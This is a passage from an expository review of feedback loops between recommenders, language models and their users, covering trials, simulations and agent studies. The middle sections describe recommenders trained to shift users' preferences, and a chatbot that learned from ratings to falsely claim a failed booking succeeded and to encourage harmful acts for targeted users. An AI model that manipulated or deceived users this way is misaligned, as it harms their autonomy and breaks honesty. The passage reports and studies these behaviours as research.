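One of their concerns is that short trials can mislead. A smoker who quits for two weeks becomes irritable and gains weight, while the benefits appear much later, so a short trial could make smoking look healthy. Feedback between users and recommenders could likewise make an effect grow, shrink or change direction after a trial ends. Stray and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this concern by running for six months. They cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and argue that their trial probably captured a stable effect.

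A longer trial can't solve the problem of *spillover*, in which one person's treatment affects someone else. Randomized trials normally assume this doesn't happen. But a user with a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared. Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded posts in participants' feeds, but they had to choose from what participants' friends posted, and nearly all of those friends still used the ordinary algorithm. To avoid spillover, researchers would have to give whole networks of friends and family the same treatment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no trial that had done so.

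A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new ranking changes each user's attitude by d, and that when everyone else's attitude shifts, a fraction m of that shift passes to her through what they say and share. If the whole platform adopts the ranking, the total shift is:

d / (1 − m)

Stray and colleagues measured an effect d of 0.027 SD. If m, the population's loop gain, is 0.5, changing the ranking for everyone would have twice that effect, or 0.054 SD. Ten times the effect would require an m of 0.9. A trial that treats a few thousand scattered people can't measure m. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they expect the additional effects to be helpful, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and creators would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive content.

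The hardest cases involve thresholds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine researchers testing whether high electricity demand causes blackouts by raising demand at randomly chosen substations. If they choose only a few, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing happens. If they choose enough, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Either way, the two groups look alike, and the researchers wrongly conclude that demand doesn't matter. The equivalent for social media would be a change in political norms that affects everyone, whether or not they use the platform.

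### The case that the effect is small

These are good reasons not to treat a null result as proof of no effect, but they are not evidence of a large one. The examples are persuasive because we already know that Duolingo teaches languages, that smoking is harmful and that overloaded grids fail, whereas it is disputed whether social media has a large effect. A null result after switching off an algorithm is as compatible with no effect as with a large, irreversible one. We also don't know the direction of the error, since some effects shrink with time, as the chatbot pilot showed.

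Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite studies that compare places where internet access or social media arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. These studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust and greater support for populists. They capture years of exposure and spillover between people, which the trials miss, but they rest on the assumption that the timing affected politics only through social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that this assumption may be hard to justify. They want researchers to combine such studies with trials and models, and to test specific design changes instead of asking whether social media as a whole is harmful.

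The strongest evidence on the other side also concerns whole societies. Williams, in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, notes that American polarization began rising decades before social media, and that between 1996 and 2016 it rose most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. A study of twelve wealthy countries over four decades found that affective polarization fell in half of them, including during years when social media use was spreading. Hysteresis and short trials can't explain these trends, because they cover entire populations over long periods. Spillover might explain part of the pattern among older people, since television and newspapers report what happens online, but it doesn't easily explain why polarization fell in half the countries studied.

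Williams is less convincing when he argues from the trials. He writes that if social media were a major cause, changing people's experience of it should dramatically change their attitudes. That is true only if the effects are quick and reversible. He also asks why platforms would damage the American right so much more than the left when they run the same algorithms for both. The X experiment suggests an answer, since a single algorithm moved Republicans and independents but not Democrats.

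One trial shows how the two sides can read the same data differently. Before the 2020 election, researchers paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Williams emphasizes that the effects on polarization, turnout and views of the candidates were close to zero. Bak-Coleman and colleagues emphasize a vote shift of 2.6%, which could decide an election but was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They find the shift striking because people had formed their opinions of the candidates over years, so even a lasting influence might have produced no change in six weeks. That may be so, but if the theory fits both a shift and no shift, this trial can't do much to support it.

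Williams concedes that the Meta trials were short, covered only two platforms and took place after Meta had changed its systems in response to criticism. He concludes with moderate confidence that social media isn't the main cause of America's problems with truth and trust, but allows that it may make some of them worse. A lasting shift of 0.12 SD in some users' policy views would be consistent with that conclusion. The Facebook trials could have missed such a shift, because they switched the algorithm off and a lasting shift would remain. It would be about four times as large as the effect Stray and colleagues found, although on different attitudes.

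The missing experiment, in which the same participants get the algorithm and then lose it, would be much easier to run on an agent. A researcher could give an agent a slanted search tool for the first half of a task and an ordinary one for the second half, then repeat the second half from the same point without the agent's saved notes. If the slant persisted with the notes but disappeared without them, the notes would be preserving the tool's influence, as the follow list can preserve the algorithm's.

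## Whether training teaches a system to change its users or itself

Platforms retrain their recommenders on users' responses, so a recommender that changes its users also changes the data it will learn from next. Developers of language models likewise train them on people's ratings and on text that other models wrote. These loops work more slowly than changes within a single run, which don't change an agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In the opinion equation, the recommender only follows the user's lean, but a system trained to maximize clicks might learn to shift that lean.

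### Russell's argument about clicks

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a click-maximizing algorithm does better by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing them what they already like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so the algorithm would get more clicks by pushing people toward extremes. He wrote as if this had already happened and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

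The argument that training teaches a recommender to change its users requires that changing them would bring in more clicks, that the system is capable of learning to do so, and that a deployed system actually did. The first is easy to believe. The second is harder to believe because the gain from changing someone is small, delayed and hard to detect amid the noise in people's clicks, while showing them what they already like brings clicks immediately. The same behaviour can also be harmless. If a recommender introduces a viewer to a channel she had never heard of, her later clicks become easier to predict, but she may only have learned what was available.

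### A two-step example

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learning algorithms on a very small problem with this structure. Put in terms of a recommender, the system can either *serve* a user something she likes now or *shift* her with something she likes less, which makes her easier to please at the next step. Shifting costs half a point now and earns a full point one step later. If the system has only served her so far, the rewards are:

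| Plan | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve, then serve | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Shift, then serve | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A myopic system, which counts only the current step's reward, serves her at both steps, because serving her earns −0.5 and shifting her earns −1. A system that adds up the rewards from both steps shifts her first. If the system counts the next step's reward at a fraction γ of its value, shifting her gives the higher total whenever γ is above one half. Only the system's horizon differs between these cases.

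Most recommenders used to maximize only short-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward maximizing long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward. YouTube and Meta have published work on this approach.

### How a myopic system can still learn to shift users

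Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick it up given enough training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. A myopic objective leaves the incentive present but hides it from the learner.

A hidden incentive to change users can start to affect a system's behavior even if no one changes its objective. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of learners with a method that periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. A learner that happens to change its environment frequently benefits from its own earlier changes, so it scores well and the method copies it. In large groups, learners often came to prefer the option with the better long-term reward, although each was still training only on its immediate reward.

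One standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without this outer loop, and kept choosing the long-term option 80 to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its choices, one shift usually came right after another, and the algorithm attributed the reward produced by the first shift to the second.

By the same logic, a company could train a myopic ranking system, test several versions for three months and keep the one that retained the most users. That would select for long-term effects on users, even if nobody at the company had thought about those effects.

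As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited another. This worked in the small tests but not in their simulation of a news recommender. There, the outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further, but only among systems that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. The drift was built into the simulation, which always made users more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top.

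### Simulated recommenders that change simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour user tampering. They define it as *learnable* if the system could raise its reward by affecting users' opinions. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

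Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for the others. They also assumed that partisans become more partisan when they see the other side's material, and the trained system exploited this. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to find out what they liked, showed them mostly right-wing items in the second quarter, which they rarely clicked, and then collected clicks on left-wing items in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked.

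A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best-performing source earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, but training still consistently produced it.

The simulated users are much easier to change than real people seem to be. Seven or eight unwelcome items change them enough for the system to regain the lost clicks within one session. In the like-minded trial on Facebook, three months with a larger share of content from the other side did not measurably change polarization.

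Carroll and colleagues asked whether a platform could predict such shifts before deploying a system. They simulated users whose preferences could shift toward ones that made their choices less random, then trained recommenders on them. They scored each recommender by engagement and by how much users would have valued the chosen items under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

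| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, also trained on the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences until they enjoyed things their original selves would not have valued. The myopic system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Hiding the incentive therefore doesn't keep users' preferences from changing, because a system can change people without being rewarded for it.

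Adding the other two scores to the objective largely fixed the problem. The change worked nearly as well when Carroll and colleagues trained the system on a model of users learned from 7,500 recorded interaction histories, which is closer to what a platform would have. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. A random feed is also an odd standard for how people would change naturally, because random recommendations drew the user toward neutral in Rossi and colleagues' model.

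### Whether a platform has done it

All these results come from simulations whose designers made users changeable. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

The audits provide some indirect evidence. If YouTube's recommender had learned to make people extreme, its recommendations should have led to more extreme videos than users chose for themselves. In the counterfactual-bot experiment, they led to less extreme ones. This counts against Russell's version of the story for YouTube after 2019, but a recommender could make viewers easier to predict without making them extreme. Brown and colleagues found that recommendations drifted toward moderately conservative videos whatever the user's politics. A system that steered everyone toward the same easy-to-serve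 tastes might produce that pattern, although a simpler explanation is that such videos were popular.

A platform could test this much more directly. It could train two ranking models on the same data, one with a long horizon and one with a short horizon, assign users to them at random, and later measure how predictable each group had become on a common set of items. Outsiders can't do this, and no platform appears to have published such a test.

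### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot's users also provide a reward when they click a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged them, and the model learned to give such replies.

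When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

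Training can produce flattery and lying without a long horizon, because both earn a good rating immediately. But one of the settings resembles the two-step example. The user asks whether to try something risky, and if she does, she enjoys it and rates the chatbot's next reply more highly. The trained model left out the dangers, which made her more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

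Real users seem to reward flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), which found that sycophantic replies are common across leading chatbots and increase users' trust, preference and dependence. Training on real people's approval therefore also creates an incentive to flatter, whether or not the model learns to act on it.

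Myopia is also less practical as a safeguard for agents. An agent's early steps matter mainly for what they make possible later, so developers who train agents on long tasks have to reward later results. If the reward includes a person's approval at the end, the early steps can also affect that person's opinion.

### A small bias passes through a model and back to people

Training can also amplify a bias without any incentive to influence people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65.3% of new groups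 "more sad".

Another 50 people then interacted with the classifier, giving their own answer for each group of faces before seeing the classifier's. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before the interaction and 56.3% during it, reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

The classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt toward "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If labels are unpredictable and 53% of them are "more sad", no strategy is more accurate than always answering "more sad", which is right 53% of the time.

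The bias did not grow in a comparison chain where people replaced the classifier. People also trusted the classifier more, changing their answers in 33% of disagreements with it and 11% of disagreements with another person.

This single pass turned a bias of 3.1 points into one of 6.3, so the loop gain was about 2, or nearly 4 by the last block. But nobody trained another classifier on the second group's answers, so we don't know whether another pass would double the bias again. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether people stayed biased afterwards. People who worked alone tended to lose their bias with practice, which suggests it might fade.

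The same process can improve judgement. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The researchers also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion, which depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. Participants picked white men as the most likely financial managers 32.4% of the time before seeing its pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

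### Different audiences, different models

If people choose chatbots partly by politics, and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots could drift apart and attract even more partisan audiences. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". The spiral as a whole is a theory, and the evidence for its parts varies:

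| Part of the spiral | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politics affects which model people choose | Measured in an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans | Democrats and Republicans differed by 10.3 points at first, and by 19.9 in a later task that paid for accuracy |
| An audience's feedback changes a model | Measured on real models trained with synthetic feedback | Paired models gave different answers to 12 to 41% of test questions |
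| Those changes affect which model people choose | Not tested | |
| The parts reinforce each other over time | Simulated | Differences grow with some settings and shrink with others |

In their feedback experiments, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on survey-based preferences. One copy's simulated audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. They asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of this disagreement could be random variation in training, since the team didn't compare copies trained on the same audience. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 runs, which is hard to attribute to chance.

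The size of the effect is less certain. With gentler training, copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4% of questions. The 90/10 split was also a stress test, far more lopsided than the choices in the human experiment. In a smaller trial with one run per condition, disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8% when both copies received feedback from the whole population. A developer could therefore prevent most of the divergence between its own models by pooling feedback, but it couldn't do much about divergence from a competitor's model with a different audience.

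The simulation has 5,000 users and four models. In each round, a model's political position, z, moves toward the average view of its audience, f, and is also pulled back toward neutral:

z(t+1) = z(t) + η·[f(t) − z(t)] − λ·z(t)

This closely resembles the opinion equation, with the model in the user's place. Here η is uptake and λ is the strength of the pull back. If the audience is k times as slanted as the model, the loop gain is 1 + η·(k − 1) − λ, so differences grow when η·(k − 1) is greater than λ. With the main settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, they grow when k is above 1.2.

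A rough calculation from the simulation's rule for choosing models puts k at about 1.6 in the main setting, which is enough for a spiral. If users care half as much about political fit, k is about 0.8 and the differences shrink. The human experiment is compatible with both values, because the same partisan gap could come from strong reactions to slight differences between models or from weaker reactions to larger ones. Törnberg and colleagues make the same point and suggest closing the feedback loop by letting people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which.

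### Training on a model's own output

Training changes a system most directly when one version learns from text that the previous version wrote. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a 2024 report by Shumailov and colleagues that indiscriminate training on such text causes "irreversible defects", in which rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. This became known as model collapse. Rare events can disappear because a finite sample can miss them, and the next model can't learn what isn't in its data.

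A model can collapse without a bias that grows in one direction, because each generation adds random errors that accumulate if nothing corrects them. A number moved up or down by repeated coin tosses drifts in a similar way, and it satisfies Jiang and colleagues' definition of weak degeneracy.

The early experiments mostly replaced the old data with each new model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the old data and adding the new. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. With replacement, prediction error rose from one generation to the next. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

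They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, generation i's new data are only 1/i of the total and add squared error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the error after one generation. A larger dataset isn't enough by itself, because if the data grow at the same rate but are all synthetic, the contributions are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases slowly but without limit.

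Fresh data can keep a model stable, just as retained data can. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a generator of the type used for images stayed stable over repeated rounds of training when 90% of the data in each round was new and real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, and that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

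Even with accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' generator of face images slowly got worse and lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and according to *Context Collapse*, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof counts a model as collapsed only if its error grows without limit, while the 0.1% result concerns whether a model keeps improving as it gets more data. A model whose error stays stable but no longer falls with more data would pass the first test and fail the second. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the current understanding is that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions, and that the outcome depends on the quality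 of the first model, the share of real data that developers keep and how the dataset grows.

The original data correspond to *a* in the opinion equation, the pull back to the starting point. Developers can add another kind of outside correction by keeping only outputs that pass a check. This works well for an agent's completed tasks, because developers can test, for example, whether a program runs. But the check has to be independent of the model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work showing that biased selection speeds up collapse, and an agent that wrote its own tests could introduce that bias.

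## How agents choose what they read, and what reading does to them

Between rounds of training, only an agent's context can change how it behaves, and the agent fills much of that context itself. It words the queries, picks which results to open and which excerpts to keep, and decides when it has read enough. At any of these steps, it could favour a conclusion it already leans toward. Few studies have tested whether agents do this, and the most direct test mainly used guesses supplied by a user.

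### Wording the query

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a wrong guess affects an agent's search. They invented small worlds of 19 to 29 very short documents so models couldn't answer from memory. A typical question was who wrote an imaginary set of tables. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong name and asked the agent to check it. The documents were balanced between the wrong name and the right one, and the agent had eight tool calls for searching and opening documents.

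The table shows how much the user's suggestion reduced three measures, in percentage points, compared with runs without one. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the right answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs that found counter-evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
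| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | No detected change | No detected change | No detected change |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly went wrong in the search itself. When Sol was working from a wrong name, it opened counter-evidence in only 66 of 200 runs, but it never settled on the wrong name in those 66.

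Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, so the keyword-matching search tool returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or just reusing a word from the question. Either would raise k, the slant of the results relative to the agent's guess. But the distinction matters for other search engines, since one that ranks by meaning might return a page refuting the guess for the same query.

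The user's suggestion is also an imperfect substitute for the agent's own initial view, because an agent may defer to a user. In another condition, Xiao and Yu had agents state their own hypothesis before searching, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. This condition is the closest to a feedback loop that the agent starts itself, but it was a weak test because the worlds were fictional and the agents had almost nothing on which to base a guess.

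Models seem to favour their own guesses in a simpler setting. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models look for a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fits. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers going up by two". The model can discover its mistake by testing 1, 2, 3, but not by testing 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules.

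In the game, all eleven set-ups, most of them using older models, proposed examples that fitted their current guess more often than examples that contradicted it. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, the ratio was about seven to one. Instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six set-ups that reasoned before answering. A search query is also a test, so an agent may word its queries in the same one-sided way. But a search engine can return a page that contradicts the agent's guess, whereas the game only answered yes or no.

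### Picking from the results

Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. Its choice among the results therefore seems to have done most of the damage.

The order of results can give an agent a lean it didn't have before. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu allowed only three tool calls and swapped the positions of two documents on the first results page, one supporting the right answer and one the wrong answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 7.6 and 66 points. (Missing responses made the tenth model's result unreliable.)

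When the researchers instead gave the models all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Order can matter when a model searches, because the model may leave some documents unopened. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 left the right one unopened in 142 of 200 runs and adopted the wrong answer in 43% of those. It never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document.

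An early difference in reading can also redirect the rest of a search. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, ran Open Deep Research, a public research agent, in 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same question, documents and first query, but one run's search tool ranked supporting documents first and the other's ranked opposing documents first. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs were using different queries, and 75.0% had selected different sequences of documents. The average slant of the first two documents differed by 0.58 between paired runs, on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures show that early reading changes the path of a search, but not that it amplifies a lean, because a different query isn't necessarily a more slanted one.

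Choosing new material to match a history can narrow what a model picks. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models rerank the sidebar recommendations of 97 YouTube users, based on their viewing histories. When told only to match a user's recent viewing, the models narrowed the range of political views near the top of the list. For users who had already watched conspiratorial or extreme videos, two of the three models also moved such videos up. Asking the models to broaden the selection and demote these videos substantially reduced users' exposure to them.

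These models were choosing for somebody else and following an instruction to match a history. An agent that judges relevance by its own earlier notes would do something similar, but Ghasemian and colleagues didn't test that.

### Keeping excerpts and deciding when to stop

An agent can't keep everything it opens, so the excerpts it saves determine what it can reread later. None of these studies tested whether an agent's lean affects which excerpts it keeps. There is more evidence about when agents stop or change direction.

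Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, studied this in data analysis rather than web search. Yang gave four agents 20,000 invented health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same in every version, but the exposure was labeled either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. In a separate test, all four agents had rated alcohol the more likely cause.

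The data contained a real harmful effect that a standard analysis revealed, but adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure could hide it. After running the standard analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of about one more command when the exposure was alcohol and 4.5 more when it was vaccination. It reported an analysis with the misleading adjustment in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs.

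An analyst should check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, so the extra work isn't a fault in itself. To separate caution from bias, Yang also built data with no real effect, where the same adjustment could create a false one. If agents had used the adjustment only because they thought it suited vaccines, they should have kept using it for vaccines. Instead, GLM-5.2 reported it in 20% of alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, and neither reported it in any vaccination run. Claude never reported it in these data, so the evidence of bias is weaker for Claude.

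GPT-5.6 Sol never reported the misleading adjustment in either version, but it was one of the two models most affected by a wrong suggestion in Xiao and Yu's searches. A model that resists bias at one step may therefore not resist it at another.

Agents can also persist with a failing line of inquiry. Xiao and Yu started some runs with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere. Qwen3-Next later found a productive line in 23.5% of these runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and one showed none.

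Letting an agent decide when to stop reading may matter less than letting it choose documents. Xiao and colleagues tested both in 4,800 runs on medical questions, comparing the agent's choices with random selection and its stopping point with a fixed limit of ten rounds. They repeated each comparison three times. For a given question, the effect of document choice on the slant of what the agent read was moderately repeatable, with a correlation of nearly 0.7 between repeats. The correlation for the effect of stopping was only about 0.1, so most of the variation in that effect was noise.

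### When finding counter-evidence is not enough

MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku nearly always found the counter-evidence, as often as they would have without the user's wrong suggestion, but they gave fewer correct answers. MiniMax opened the counter-evidence in 135 runs and still followed the suggestion in 45% of them. The main problem for these models was that they didn't use the counter-evidence in their answers.

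*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar case in a longer task. An agent running on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. In its report, the agent raised the possibility that these data were harder than real data, then dismissed it with irrelevant arguments. Yet an earlier version of its own experiment had reached 100%. This is only one logged failure, but it shows that an agent can write down the right objection and still not act on it.

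More balanced reading won't necessarily correct an agent. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Asking before and after

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how reading changes a model's answers. The researchers asked a model a question, had it complete an activity that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again.

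The four activities were:

- *Debate*, in which two models argued opposing sides.
- *Persuasion*, in which one model tried to change the other's position over ten rounds.
- *In-depth reading*, in which the researchers put up to 80,000 words of a book, report or speech directly into the context.
- *Research*, in which an agent searched the web for material about one of the same works and wrote a summary.

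The debates and persuasion attempts were about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debate and 72.7% after the most effective form of persuasion. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9% and 29.3%. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which the models disagreed, so these rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

The reading and research experiments used 51 political questions and 14 works, half conservative and half progressive, from Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* to Karl Marx's *Capital*. To measure *stated belief*, the researchers had the model choose between two opposing statements, such as supporting or opposing stricter immigration controls. To test behaviour, they gave the model tasks with tools. In one task, it worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny a traveller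 who had no documents. Another model then judged which political position the action implied. This is a loose measure of belief, since an agent might deny entry because travellers normally need documents.

| Model | Stated beliefs changed: reading | Stated beliefs changed: research | Tool choices changed: reading | Tool choices changed: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
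| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Stated beliefs changed more after assigned reading than after self-directed research in all six models, and the gap was widest for Grok 4 and GPT-5. Tool choices changed by similar amounts after both activities. But the paper's results for individual works don't always match these totals. After reading, they average 10.4% for GPT-5's stated beliefs and 32.5% for Grok 4's tool choices. If the second figure is right, Grok 4's tool choices changed more after reading than after research.

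Reading tended to move the models' stated beliefs toward the politics of the text. Conservative works had more effect, probably because the models began with mostly progressive answers and had more room to move in the other direction. These changes were large compared with the results of the Facebook trials, where altering people's feeds for months had no measurable effect on their attitudes. The comparison is rough, because filling a model's context with a book is a much stronger intervention than slightly changing a person's feed.

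### How much of the change is chance?

A language model can give different answers to the same question even if it has read nothing in between. Geng and colleagues report no control in which models answered twice without reading anything. Their significance tests compare the share of changed answers with zero, and a share can't be negative, so a model that answered inconsistently could show a significant change even if the reading had no influence on it.

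Claude changed an average of 27% of its stated beliefs after reading a conservative work and 9% after reading a progressive one. Real influence could produce this difference, since Claude's starting point was progressive. After research, the averages were 10% for conservative works and 11% for progressive ones. This suggests that much of the change after research was ordinary inconsistency, or at least had little to do with the work's politics.

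GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so it must have answered these questions fairly consistently, and chance is unlikely to explain most of its change after reading. Gemini's tool choices look much noisier, since between 23% and 33% of them changed after each of the 14 works, whatever the work's politics.

### Why research had less effect

Geng and colleagues suggest that research agents changed less because they kept less text. The prompt told the agents to copy each source in full into the context, but they often saved short excerpts and summaries instead. The researchers attribute this to model providers' copyright restrictions. In a separate test of length, longer passages from conservative works generally produced larger shifts. Progressive works usually produced a shift early or not at all.

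Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular sentences were responsible for the changed answers. For each question, they found the sentences in a work most closely related to the topic, then either replaced them with a placeholder or gave the model only those sentences. This test covered ten questions and six works. Grok changed 90% of its answers when given the full conservative works, far above its average in the main experiment, and still changed 90% when placeholders replaced the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than the specific information it contains about a topic.

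But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 76.7% of Grok's answers. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so the full text changed only four more. This supports the idea that no particular passage is essential, but it weakens the explanation based on short excerpts, because a few well-chosen sentences worked almost as well as a book. Research agents may have kept the wrong sentences, or their summaries may have been more neutral than the originals. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of models the full sources an agent found and another group only its notes.

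The study measured how reading changed the model's answers, but it didn't test a feedback loop. The researchers assigned the works, even in the research condition, and a changed answer had no influence on what the model searched for next. They also asked the second round of questions immediately, and nobody knows how quickly the effect would fade within a long run as unrelated work filled the context. The effect could not outlast the context unless the agent saved something from it, because the model's weights hadn't changed.

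### When another agent does the pushing

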